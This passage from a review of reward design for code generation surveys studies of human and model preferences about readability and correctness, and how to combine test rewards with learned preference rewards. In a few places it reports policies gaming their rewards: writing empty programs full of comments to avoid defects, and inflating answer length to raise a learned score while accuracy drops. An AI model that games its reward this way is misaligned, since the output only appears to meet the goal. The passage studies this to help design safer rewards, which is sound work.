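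The experts' 83.2% agreement is good, but it covers all kinds of pairs, including those where one program fails. Zhuo and colleagues say that the remaining disagreements often involved programs that both ran but handled input, error messages or interaction differently, so agreement is probably lower when both programs work. For illustration, if half the pairs had an obvious winner on which the experts always agreed, they would have agreed on only 66% of the other pairs. Choosing at random would give 50% if they had to pick a side.

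Visitors can also run a program without testing it thoroughly. In 72% of the recorded sessions, they interacted with the result for 30 seconds or less. More than a third of the requests were for web pages, and another 16% were for games. A quick look at either shows a lot about its appearance but very little about how it handles unusual inputs.

Still, these votes seem to measure something that tests don't. BigCodeArena's ranking of models correlated at 0.68 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking, but only at 0.43 with the ranking from BigCodeBench, a test-based benchmark of Python tasks. Both figures are rough because they are based on ten models at most. BigCodeBench also covers a narrower range of work, so taste is only one possible explanation for the difference.

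The researchers then turned the votes into BigCodeReward, a benchmark for models that judge code. The judges chose the first answer, the second or a tie. They saw either the conversation alone or the conversation and the programs' output, such as error logs and screenshots. None was specially trained on these votes. The table shows how often some of the 15 judges matched the visitor's vote.

| Judge | Without output | With output |
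|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Seeing the code's output made 13 of the 15 judges more accurate. The other two, both InternVL3 models, became much less accurate, perhaps because they handled the screenshots badly. Accuracy improved most on diagrams, which makes sense because a diagram is hard to picture from its source code. Zhuo and colleagues describe the gains on problem-solving tasks as smaller, but in their results these gains are larger on average than those on games.

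The best judge in the table scores well below the human experts' 80% to 86%. These models are old, and newer ones may do better. But the result suggests that a reward for preferences among programs should also use execution feedback, even when tests can't be used to determine which program is better.

### Which qualities can developers judge?

A vote for one program over another doesn't show whether the voter noticed a difference in speed or security. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured this directly with CodePrefBench, a set of paired programs in which a tool had already established which was better. Eighteen software developers judged the pairs, three to a pair, and the majority vote decided each result.

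If the developers saw no difference between the two items in a pair, the researchers counted half a point. This makes the scores hard to read, so the last column of the table leaves out those pairs and shows how often the developers were right when they did choose.

| Quality | How the researchers knew | Score | No difference seen | Right when they chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Running tests | 84.9% | 18.8% | 93% |
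| Efficiency | Counting processor instructions | 74.9% | 10.6% | 78% |
| Security | Security analyser | 59.7% | 73.9% | 87% |

The developers were very good at recognising correct programs. On security, they expressed no preference for almost three quarters of the pairs, though they were rarely wrong when they did. A reward based on their preferences would therefore contain little information about security, and adding annotators with the same background might not help. Efficiency is more worrying, because they usually expressed a preference and were wrong about one time in five. Their confidence was a poor guide, since they reported more confidence about security than about efficiency.

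There is little reason to ask people about a quality that a tool can measure. Both programs in each efficiency pair were correct, so the pairs show that human preferences can pick out a real difference between working programs, but counting instructions does it better. For security, most of the models tested scored above 90%, far ahead of the developers, though the models had an easier target because the analyser looks for known patterns.

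Human judgment was also expensive. Each pair took a total of 23.4 minutes of developers' time, which Liu and colleagues valued at $6.10 at California's minimum wage.

CodePrefBench also tests general preference. The researchers took 309 programming tasks, had a model write eight solutions to each and picked the two whose text differed most. Three developers then said which they would use. Only 145 tasks (47%) produced a preference without conflict. Three people choosing at random would all agree 25% of the time, so the developers shared some standards, but more than half of the tasks had no clear answer to learn. The researchers didn't require both programs to be correct, so some of the agreement may come from one of them being broken.

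Comments made the trained preference models worse at judging correctness, which should concern anyone using these models as rewards. Liu and colleagues had trained the models on code without comments. When they left the comments in at evaluation, accuracy on correctness fell by 6% to 10%, while the results for efficiency and security hardly changed. They suspect that a confident comment makes faulty code look right. Figl and colleagues found that human readers also preferred commented code, but the programs in that study worked equally well, and the comments may have helped people learn.

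### Do arena ratings reflect instructions as well as tests?

Some non-functional qualities become easy to check once a user asks for them. In *SWE-IF* (first posted in 2025 as *Vibe Checker*), Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 30 instructions about Python code, each of which a program can verify. They started with more than 800 rules from Ruff, a static checker, and removed those that were too narrow or that a strong model already followed almost every time.

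The 30 instructions cover coding style (9), logic (9), documentation (6), error handling (4) and the choice of libraries (2). One limits lines to 79 characters. Others allow at most two branches in a function, require a certain format for documentation, or require `pathlib` instead of the older `os.path` functions. A script checks the code against each instruction and returns a pass or fail.

The researchers added five suitable instructions to each of about 2,200 existing programming tasks and tested 31 models. On the practical tasks from BigCodeBench, the best model followed all five in 46.75% of cases when it received them together. On contest problems, the best result was 40.95%. The instructions didn't change what the programs had to do, but they made the programs less likely to work. With all five, the share of practical tasks solved fell by an average of 5.8% of its original value,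 or 9.3% when the instructions arrived one at a time. Claude Opus 4, however, did slightly better with the instructions than without them when it received them all at once.

To find out whether people care about this, the researchers used ratings from LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena. Its coding section had more than 800,000 votes. They combined two scores for each model:

combined score = α × instruction following + (1 − α) × functional correctness

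The combined score mixes correctness and instruction following in proportions set by α, which ranged from 0 to 1. On practical tasks, it matched the arena ratings best at α = 0.4 for Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves, and at α = 0.7 for Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings. Both mixtures clearly beat either score alone. Instruction following alone beat correctness alone by more than 0.1 in Spearman correlation on practical tasks, but correctness was the better predictor on contest problems.

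I think this is weaker evidence than it looks. The best mixture can't do worse than either score alone, because α can be 0 or 1, and the researchers chose α using the same ratings they were trying to predict. The best α did fall between 0 and 1 for both sets of tasks and both kinds of correlation, which is some evidence for combining the scores. But only 30 models had an arena rating, and models that follow instructions well tend to be better in many other ways.

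A developer also can't use the value of α to set the weight of each score in a reward, because α depends on how widely the models' scores are spread. Stretching one scale would change the best α even if people's preferences stayed the same. Because the comparison is between models, it can't show that a voter who sees two working programs picks the one that follows more of these instructions, which most arena users never gave.

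LMArena publishes these ratings with and without an adjustment for style, such as an answer's length and formatting. Without the adjustment, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 115 points on coding, so it should win about 66% of votes between the two. With the adjustment, its lead falls to 40 points, or about 56% of votes. More than half of the lead is therefore associated with style. This doesn't prove that appearances swayed voters, since a longer answer may explain the code better, but a reward model trained on the raw votes would learn to favor that style.

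### Do experts agree about readable code?

None of this isolates readability. The closest study is *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, posted May 2026). It uses almost 3,000 pairs of Python programs that solve the same problem but differ in one of four qualities: commenting, modularity (how far the code is split into separate functions), computational complexity or readability. For commenting and modularity, the researchers had a model rewrite existing code, then reviewed the results by hand. The other pairs are human-written solutions from public collections.

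Seventy-three people with software engineering experience and computer science degrees rated the pairs of programs, with three people rating each pair. The scale ran from 0, a strong preference for the first program, to 5, a strong preference for the second, with no neutral option. One pair contained two versions of a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, one with a few comments and the other with a comment on nearly every step. One expert preferred the heavily commented version as strongly as the scale allowed, and the other two preferred the shorter one. As printed, both versions crash when given 0.

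The table shows the average gap between two experts' ratings of the same pair.

| Quality | Pairs | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Commenting | 765 | 1.93 |
| Modularity | 706 | 1.81 |
| Complexity | 1,030 | 1.67 |
| Readability | 442 | 1.49 |

If the experts had picked numbers from 0 to 5 uniformly at random, the average gap would have been 1.94. Their ratings for commenting were therefore no closer together than random ones. They agreed more about readability, though not closely.

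Random ratings are only a rough comparison, because the expected gap depends on which parts of the scale people use. A developer also needs to know whether the experts prefer the same program, which the gap doesn't reliably show. Ratings of 2 and 3 are one point apart but favour different programs, while ratings of 3 and 5 are two points apart and favour the same one. The researchers deliberately didn't report a standard measure of agreement because they regard these choices as subjective, so it is unclear how often the experts would have given a pair opposite labels.

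Experts who agreed about readability may have been agreeing about complexity. Mokhova and colleagues measured readability with a formula based on features such as line length and the number of loops, and they chose pairs in which the more readable program was also less complex. The experts also saw a label describing the difference between the two programs, so they may have been rating the general principle as much as the code.

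Language models did not resolve the disagreement. The researchers asked 13 of them to choose between two descriptions, such as minimal and extensive commenting, and then between two programs that fit those descriptions. GPT-5 mini's two choices agreed only 25% of the time. Qwen3-8B's agreed 90% of the time, but the model was choosing by position and changed its choice every time the researchers swapped the order of the options.

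Five of the models then rated the pairs on the experts' scale, and most used the ends of the scale far more than the experts did. GPT-5 mini's ratings had a similar overall spread to the experts', but on individual pairs they were 1.85 points away from the experts' average, so a model can match the range of human opinion and still judge a particular program poorly. Qwen3-Coder-30B came closer, at 1.25 points, although a model that always leans the same way can get near the average by accident. The researchers also examined 20 disagreements about complexity and found that GPT-5 mini sometimes judged the code by its comments or libraries.

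### Why disagreement limits a single reward

Suppose 60% of programmers prefer a compact version of some function and 40% prefer one with more comments. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that predicts this split perfectly will score the compact version higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, a small difference that correctly represents a mild majority.

Training then exaggerates the majority's preference. If the two versions start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the exact solution from the first section makes the compact version 58 times as likely as the other. The policy writes the compact version 98% of the time, so the 40% of users who wanted comments almost never get them. About 60% of users receive the version they prefer, and no reward that scores the versions the same way for everyone can do better. A policy given each user's preference could satisfy all of them.

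A stronger penalty would keep more variety, but it wouldn't help the policy match the right version to the right person. With a 60–40 split in preferences, the majority among three randomly chosen annotators favours the less popular version 35% of the time. Collecting more labels would give a better record of what most people want, but it wouldn't help with matching either, and the minority would be just as dissatisfied.

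Some disagreement is noise, where the same person might choose differently on another day. The maintainers' reviews suggest that this matters. The maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches but rated them, on average, 90% of the way to being mergeable, so the dispute was often over small details. Averaging more judgments reduces noise but not stable differences in taste, and none of these studies measures how much of each there is.

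Context explains another part of the disagreement. In a survey by Mokhova and colleagues, 25 programmers said that their choices on all four qualities depended on the project's requirements. A comment on every step may suit a tutorial but annoy the maintainer of a large library. People who disagree in general may agree on what suits a particular project if the prompt includes its conventions. If a user asks for short functions or a particular documentation style, the policy can follow that request and doesn't need a model of average taste.

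### What carries over to Stack Overflow votes?

None of these studies uses community votes, so they support only indirect conclusions about votes. The finding on security probably applies to votes too, because developers usually missed differences in security even when they were looking for them, and most people who vote on Stack Overflow aren't looking. This fits the earlier studies in which votes barely separated secure answers from insecure ones.

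The 80% to 86% agreement in BigCodeArena is much less likely to carry over to Stack Overflow votes. BigCodeArena visitors saw two fresh answers at the same time and ran the code. Stack Overflow users may not run anything, and their votes also reward early answers and clear explanations. The BigCodeArena figure is therefore a poor estimate of how reliable a vote-based preference pair is.

The maintainers' judgments differ even more from Stack Overflow votes. The maintainers knew their projects' conventions and would have to maintain the code, while someone who upvotes an answer may need it only once.

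Large vote totals average over many more people than the three who rated each pair in the expert study, so they can reveal a majority preference that three experts would miss. But that majority consists of people who came to the site with a question, and we can't tell from a total whether the rest were indifferent or strongly disagreed. In the Java data, higher-scoring answers had only slightly fewer readability violations, and code length may explain even that difference. Votes may therefore contain a little information about readability, mostly about how easy the code is to learn from.

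The evidence on idiom is thinner. None of these studies directly measures whether people find code idiomatic, and voters could favour a familiar style over a more idiomatic one. Python gained `pathlib` in 2014, so anyone who upvoted an `os.path` answer before then did not have it as an alternative. Those votes still count, and a reward model trained on them could learn to favour `os.path` even when a current project requires `pathlib`.

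## How can readability and idiom be rewarded without losing correctness?

A reward model can sometimes learn from a software project's history that `pathlib` has largely replaced `os.path`, which it can't learn from votes on old answers. When a programmer rewrites a file to use the newer library and the project's maintainers accept the change, the two versions form a preference pair. Both versions usually work, and the person who chose between them had a reason to care about the code.

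### Preference pairs from merged code

Paul and colleagues collected pairs like this to train Themis, a family of reward models released in May 2026. They searched GitHub for commits, the recorded changes to a project, and kept those that altered a single file, belonged to a merged pull request, and were not later reversed. They sorted the commits by five criteria: functional correctness, speed, memory use, security, and a combined criterion for readability and maintainability.

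To find readability commits, they searched for terms such as "refactor", "dead code" and "pep8" (Python's official style guide), trained a classifier on the results, and used it to find more. They kept only the changes that several language models all labeled as having one clear purpose. They also prompted a model to write a request that either version of the file could plausibly answer. This produced 126,586 pairs in eight programming languages. Pairs from other sources, such as programs with deliberately inserted bugs, brought the training set to more than 350,000.

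A merged commit is better evidence about readability than an upvote, because an upvote may reflect the explanation around the code or a position near the top of the page. But language models classified which commits were readability improvements, so the labels are not purely human. The invented request also leaves out the project's conventions. If one project splits up long functions and another merges short ones, the reward model gets conflicting labels without the information that would explain the difference.

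The pairs provide less evidence about idiom. The search terms for readability include "modernize" but no form of the word "idiom", although the classifier may have found some idiomatic rewrites anyway. All the training commits date from March 2019 or earlier. Python gained its `match` statement in 2021, so no commit in the set could adopt it. Old commits, unlike old votes, are easy to replace with newer ones, because programmers still make commits every day.

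Idiom depends on the language. Of two models each trained on 50,000 pairs, the one trained only on Python averaged 86.01% on Python across the five criteria, slightly better than the 85.24% of the one trained on all eight languages. On Go, the Python-only model averaged 72.56%, against 87.95% for the mixed model. A developer who wants idiomatic Go therefore probably needs training examples in Go or similar languages.

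### Which reward models recognise readable code?

Paul and colleagues also built a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs and tested more than 50 reward models on it. The table shows how often four of them scored the better program higher.

| Reward model | Main training signal | Correctness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | Test results | 82.48% | 59.44% |
| WorldPM-72B-RLHFLow | Community votes, then other preferences | 86.02% | 70.38% |
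| Athene-RM-70B | General preferences | 87.69% | 75.45% |
| Themis-RM-32B | Code preferences on five criteria | 94.27% | 87.59% |

The models in the table differ in size, starting model and amount of data as well as in training signal, so their scores can't show that merged commits teach a model more about readability than votes do, or that votes teach it more than test results do. WorldPM's score can't be credited to votes either, since its developers trained it further on 800,000 preference pairs from other sources.

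Themis also has an advantage because 1,371 of the benchmark's 1,499 readability pairs (91%) come from the same mining method as its training data. The researchers used different repositories and later commits for the benchmark, so Themis was not trained on the answers, but it was trained on the same kind of question, with requests written in the same way. Data that matches the benchmark matters more here than model size. Even the smallest Themis model, with 0.6 billion parameters, beat the 70-billion-parameter Athene on readability, by 78.79% to 75.45%.

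A fairer comparison is between CodeScaler, the reward model trained on verified test results, and the general preference models from which its developers started.

| Size | Correctness, before and after | Readability, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 82.36% → 80.85% | 68.78% → 67.38% |
| 4B | 86.40% → 85.58% | 74.38% → 72.05% |
| 8B | 87.25% → 87.42% | 75.05% → 73.45% |

Readability scores fell at every model size, by at most 2.4 points. Training on test results seems to slightly weaken a model's existing grasp of style. The larger AceCodeRM model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 46.36% on readability, slightly worse than guessing.

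### Does learning one quality teach another?

To see how the criteria interact, Paul and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-parameter Themis model with parts of the recipe missing.

| Version of Themis-RM-8B | Correctness | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 91.75% | 86.06% |
| Only correctness pairs | 90.31% | 62.34% |
| Only readability pairs | 76.56% | 71.11% |
| All pairs, but no prompt naming the criterion | 90.60% | 82.05% |
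| Separate models for each criterion, merged | 83.58% | 62.36% |

A model trained only on correctness was nearly as good at judging correctness as the full model, but not much better than chance at judging readability. This fits the results for AceCodeRM and suggests that developers can't expect a good correctness model to judge readability well too.

The readability-only model's result is more surprising, because it was 15 points worse at judging readability than the model trained on everything. This may be partly because it was trained on far fewer pairs. Pairs about bugs and speed may also teach a model to follow what a program does, which helps it judge whether a rewrite is simpler or just different. Paul and colleagues conclude that correctness training transfers to the other qualities better than the reverse. But the model trained on readability scored higher on correctness (76.56%)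 than the model trained on correctness did on readability (62.34%), possibly because the correctness pairs are easier.

Specifying which criterion the model should apply added four points on readability and about one on correctness. Most training pairs came with a short instruction naming a single criterion, so the model can score one program separately for correctness and for readability. A developer can therefore build a reward that uses tests for correctness and the model only for readability.

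An earlier stage of Themis's training, on general preferences, did include Stack Exchange votes. Of its roughly 100,000 pairs, 12,139 paired high-scoring answers from technical forums with low-scoring ones, and 7,068 came from arena votes. In versions of the model trained without two auxiliary losses, the whole stage raised accuracy on correctness from 86.43% to 89.43% and on readability from 80.58% to 82.55%. No experiment removed only the votes, which made up about a fifth of the pairs, so they may account for some or none of the two-point gain in readability.

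All of these figures measure how well a model judges finished code. Paul and colleagues also had the models pick correct programs out of lists of 40, but they did not train a policy on a Themis readability score. A reward model that is right 87% of the time on human commits could still make errors that a policy would learn to exploit.

### Rewarding what a tool can check

Some parts of readability don't need a learned judge. A tool can detect missing type annotations, unreachable code or a line that is too long, and it gives the same verdict every time. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, built a reward from such a tool and unit tests. Their method, called REAL, uses

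reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × fraction of tests passed

where quality is 1 if the tool finds no defect and 0 otherwise. Code that doesn't run gets −1. For security tasks, the researchers wrote their own detectors, which follow untrusted input through a program to see whether it reaches, say, a database query. For maintainability they used MyPy, which checks the types in Python code. "Maintainable" therefore means that MyPy has no complaints, and a program with meaningless variable names can qualify.

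The next table shows their results for a 7-billion-parameter model on 519 programming problems, using each reward alone and then both.

| Training reward | Passes all tests | No MyPy defects | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 58.96% | 15.80% | 10.79% |
| Tests only | 66.67% | 15.03% | 12.14% |
| MyPy only | 56.45% | 94.41% | 54.14% |
| Tests and MyPy | 66.67% | 92.29% | 62.04% |

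Here the combined reward did not reduce correctness and lowered quality by only about two points. Asking the starting model for maintainable code raised its MyPy score to just 23.12%, so prompting alone did not match the improvement from training.

The trade-off was worse on a set of security tasks, where the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, passed 73.17% of the tasks after training on tests alone and 58.54% with the combined reward. The 7B model lost only 2.4 points on the same tasks. Larger models may be better able to satisfy both demands at once.

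Leaving quality out of the reward can also make code worse. On database tasks, the share of the 7B model's programs with no detected vulnerabilities fell from 88.24% to 5.88% after training on tests alone. Programs that build a query by pasting in the user's text pass the tests, and that reward did not penalize them. But when an early experiment rewarded quality alone, the policy learned to write empty programs and comments, which contain no defects.

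### Imitation or preference training?

Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, compared training methods on six qualities, using labels from tests and tools rather than human judgments. They used Pylint to find code smells (signs of poor structure) and counted processor instructions to measure efficiency, independent paths through a program to measure complexity, and tokens to measure conciseness. The shortest program isn't always the most readable, so these measures are at best partial substitutes for human judgment.

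The researchers trained six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters in three ways: supervised training, which imitates the preferred programs; DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected programs; and supervised training followed by DPO. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. Each figure, except in the security row, is the share of 500 problems on which at least one of five attempts was correct and had the named quality.

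| Quality | Before | Supervised | DPO | Supervised, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.8% | 27.0% | 25.4% | 25.8% |
| Free of code smells | 18.0% | 23.6% | 23.0% | 22.6% |
| Efficient | 18.4% | 18.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Simple | 6.6% | 22.8% | 18.6% | 20.4% |
| Concise | 11.4% | 17.0% | 16.2% | 18.2% |
| Secure (separate benchmark) | 70.2% | 86.8% | 71.9% | 86.4% |

Yin and colleagues argue that supervised training is enough for correctness, security and code smells, where a tool can confirm that an answer is as good as possible. They recommend adding DPO for efficiency, simplicity and conciseness, where a better program may always exist. The evidence for adding DPO is thin. The gain on conciseness in the table is six problems out of 500, and on simplicity, supervised training alone did better for five of the six models.

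Most of the gain in conciseness came from imitation. Supervised training raised the share of the 7B model's correct programs that were more concise than a reference solution from 43.3% to 94.9%, and adding DPO raised it to 97.7%. A developer who can identify the best-written of several correct programs can therefore achieve much of the improvement by training the policy to copy it.

The researchers suggest that DPO also reduced the pass rate. The simplicity pairs contained only programs that had passed their tests, yet adding DPO usually lowered the share of problems with a correct and simple answer. In the researchers' example of how this can happen, a policy gives three answers probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the only training pair prefers the first to the second. DPO can reach a perfect loss with probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8. The preferred answer has become less likely, and the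 probability has moved to the third answer, which was not in the training pair and could be a program that fails. Using only correct programs in the pairs therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy stays correct.

### Adding the signals, or using one as a gate

In reinforcement learning, the developer can test every new program, so correctness stays in the reward throughout. The developer must still decide how to combine it with preference. The four answers to the list problem from the first section show why that choice matters. A is the neat correct line, B is the clumsy correct loop, C loses the order of the list, and D has a syntax error. The table shows three ways to combine their test rewards with invented preference scores, and gives the resulting advantages in brackets.

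| Answer | Test | Preference | Sum | Preference only if the tests pass | Ranked by correctness first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 (+1.09) | 3.0 (+1.51) | 1st (+2.00) |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 (+0.27) | 1.5 (+0.30) | 2nd (+0.67) |
| C | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 (+0.27) | 0 (−0.90) | 3rd (−0.67) |
| D | 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 (−1.63) | 0 (−0.90) | 4th (−2.00) |

With a plain sum, the wrong answer C ties with the correct answer B, and training makes both more likely. REAL's reward can produce the same tie. If α is one half, a program that fails every test but has perfect type annotations gets 0.5, and so does a correct program with one annotation missing.

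Counting preference only when the tests pass removes the tie, because C then gets nothing for being short and familiar. But the preference score must not go below zero. If B's preference score were −1.5, its total would be −0.5, and the correct loop would rank below a syntax error. Developers can avoid this by first converting the preference scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a gate of this kind to train a code model. Its learned reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, judged the reasoning that the model wrote before its program, and counted only if the program passed every test. Averaged over several benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct scored 50.4% before training, 54.9% after training without the reasoning reward, and 58.5% after training with it. This is good evidence that a gated learned reward need not reduce correctness. The evidence is weaker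 for readability rewards, because better reasoning directly helps a model write correct code, while better variable names may not.

The last column of the table follows *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026), which sorts answers by correctness, uses preference only to order answers with the same test result, and then spaces the advantages evenly from +2 to −2. Unlike the gate, this method distinguishes between wrong answers, so it ranks C above D. That could help on hard problems where no answer passes, but it also encourages one wrong program over another based on preference alone.

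*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) keeps more of the detail in the learned scores by rescaling them into separate ranges for correct and incorrect answers. For example, failing programs might score between 0 and 0.2, and passing ones between 0.8 and 1.

### How much weight should preference get?

A developer who prefers a sum can still protect correctness by giving the tests enough weight. Pronesti and colleagues state the condition. With a reward of

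α × test + (1 − α) × preference

every passing answer is sure to beat every failing one only if α is larger than (1 − α) times the range of the preference scores. If the scores run from 0 to 1, α must be above 0.5. In the list example they run from −2 to 2, a range of 4, so α must be above 0.8.

A much smaller change is enough to break the tie between B and C. Doubling the weight of the test gives totals of 4.0, 2.5, 1.5 and −2.0, which puts B ahead. But C now sits exactly at the group's average, so training still doesn't discourage it. A learned score also has no fixed range, so as the policy finds answers that the reward model scores higher and higher, a test weight that was safe at the start can become too small.

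Pronesti and colleagues compared several ways to combine a program's check of the final answer with a learned model's score for the reasoning on mathematics problems. The figures are averages over seven benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | 37.4% |
| Sum with 20% weight on correctness | 36.0% |
| Sum with 50% weight on correctness | 37.5% |
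| Sum with 80% weight on correctness | 39.5% |
| Each reward normalised separately, then added | 37.6% |
| Ranked by correctness first | 42.1% |

Giving correctness more weight helped, and giving it strict priority helped more. The mathematics results come from one training run per method, and Pronesti and colleagues also tested the method on medicine but not on code. *VeriGate* (2026), which also scores individual reasoning steps, reports a similar result. Using a gate to keep the correctness reward separate from the step scores worked better than mixing it into every step at a fixed weight.

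*GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately. In the list example this puts B well ahead of C, by 1.00 to −0.35, but it doesn't guarantee such a result in general. When all the preference scores in a group are close together, normalisation magnifies the small differences, which can then outweigh a failed test. The method worked well for objectives that a program can measure. When the researchers trained a 7B model on coding problems with one reward for passing tests and another for staying within a length limit, separate normalisation raised the pass rate on one contest benchmark by 2.6 points over ordinary GRPO, with almost no increase in overlong answers.

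*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends using preference rewards only for secondary goals and making them depend on correct execution where possible. The published comparisons support this advice, but most of them concern reasoning quality, and none of those discussed above uses human judgments of code readability.

### When every program passes

If the group contains only A and B, preference is the only signal left. A developer who wants readable code hopes for this, but it is also where the reward is least protected.

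Reducing the weight of preference doesn't help in this case. If the developer multiplies the preference scores by 0.1, A gets a total of 1.2 and B gets 1.05, but GRPO's normalisation still gives them advantages of +1 and −1. The smaller weight matters only in groups that also contain failures. To make a weak preference produce a weak update, the developer has to drop the division by the standard deviation, as Cursor does for Composer, or ignore differences below some minimum. G3PO's ranking has the same problem, because the best and worst of a group get +2 and −2 unless their scores are equal.

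Groups in which every attempt passes become more common as the policy improves. If a policy passes each attempt at a problem with probability 0.5, all eight attempts in a group will pass only 0.4% of the time. At 0.9 the figure is 43%, and at 0.99 it is 92%. A gated reward therefore starts out mostly as a test reward and gradually becomes a preference reward, even if the developer never changes the formula.

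By then the policy can be learning to score higher with the reward model without improving the code. Pronesti and colleagues trained for three times as long as usual to see the effect.

| Method | Training | Accuracy | Learned score | Answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Usual | 76.4% | 0.65 | 410 |
| Sum | Three times as long | 74.8% | 0.91 | 981 |
| Correctness first | Usual | 78.1% | 0.64 | 395 |
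| Correctness first | Three times as long | 77.6% | 0.77 | 740 |

Putting correctness first limited the loss of accuracy to half a point. But the learned score still rose while accuracy fell, and the answers became almost twice as long. A readability reward could similarly lead a model to fill working programs with comments. A correctness gate would not prevent this, because it protects only what the tests measure.

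Gating also depends on the tests being right. If the tests for the list problem never check the order, C passes, and the gated totals become 3.0 for A, 1.5 for B and 2.5 for C. C, which is wrong, then beats the correct loop in B by a full point, whereas a test reward alone would have scored them equally. Tests can also be too narrow, and a correct program that fails one loses all credit for being well written. Pronesti and colleagues acknowledge that their method passes on both kinds of error in full, while a weighted sum would let preference partly compensate. A developer should therefore fix weak tests before adding a gated preference reward.

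### Does the order of training matter?

Developers can instead train for correctness first and style afterwards. The policy then produces enough working programs for style comparisons to be useful, and developers can stop the style stage early. DeepSeek-R1's developers similarly left general preference rewards until late in training.

No experiment described here tests this order directly for human preferences about code. In the closest one, Ouyang and colleagues tried the reverse order, rewarding Qwen2.5-Coder first for format, then for syntax, then for a good Pylint score, and finally for passing tests. Training moved to the next stage when the model's recent performance crossed a threshold.

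| Reward for Qwen2.5-Coder | HumanEval | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 91.5% | 72.0% | 29.1% |
| Four rewards added together | 87.2% | 71.2% | 30.8% |
| The same four in stages | 90.2% | 73.3% | 30.3% |

Introducing the rewards in stages beat adding them together on two of the three benchmarks, but it did not clearly beat rewarding tests alone. The differences are small, and each setting was run only once. Ouyang and colleagues measured only whether the final programs passed their tests, so it is also unclear whether any gains in tidiness from the Pylint stage lasted through the later training on tests.

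The main risk of separate stages is that once a reward is removed, the policy can drift away from what that reward taught it. A final style stage can erode correctness in the same way unless the tests stay in the reward. Keeping the tests as a gate throughout training and adding the preference score late would avoid both problems, and it adds little work because the developer is already running the tests.

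### Written rubrics

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a language model uses to score an answer. Rubrics are useful for readability because experts often disagree about style in general, but a rubric can specify what one project wants. For example, it can reward short functions in one repository and detailed comments in another. A developer can also correct a bad rule by editing it.

Rubrics are easy to combine with a check that code must pass before it is scored. *PrismaCoder* (2026) describes training models to write code that produces images and other visual results. The harness runs each program and gives a reward of 0 to any that fails to run or displays nothing. A judge scores the rest against rubrics for the code and its visual output. Running without an error is a much weaker condition than passing tests, but a page's appearance is hard to test in any other way.

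Rubric rewards have produced modest results on ordinary programming problems. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model wrote a rubric for each of 12,000 problems, and unit tests checked the programs. Training an 8-billion-parameter model with one rubric score for the whole answer did not beat a test-based method on two of four benchmarks. Scoring each step separately did 0.18 to 1.47 points better and gave the best result on three of the four. The rubrics described how to solve the problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rubric can improve style.

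Applying the rubric in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* still required human labels. KAT-Coder's developers studied their coding agent's failed attempts and wrote criteria for reproducing a bug before fixing it, checking the fix afterwards and using tools sensibly. An untrained judge applied these criteria too leniently, so the developers had people mark which ones past attempts had broken. They then trained a judge on those labels, with a penalty for reporting too many violations.

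Judges that write out a score also have trouble comparing working programs. On Paul and colleagues' benchmark, a 14-billion-parameter judge built to follow rubrics picked the more readable program only 24.95% of the time. That is far below chance, most likely because the judge often gave both programs the same score and the benchmark counted ties as mistakes. Paul and colleagues blame the coarse scale of written scores, and found that judges did even worse when they had to invent their own rubrics.

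A tie is less of a problem for training than that figure suggests. Two working programs with equal scores have equal advantages, so the policy doesn't learn to prefer either one, which is the right outcome if experts would disagree about which is better. A reward model with a continuous score nearly always gives one program a higher score, even if the difference is tiny.

The clearest items in a rubric, such as the line-length limit in *SWE-IF*, may not need a judge. A project can check these rules in the same gate as its tests and leave the judge to decide whether the names make sense and the functions are divided sensibly.
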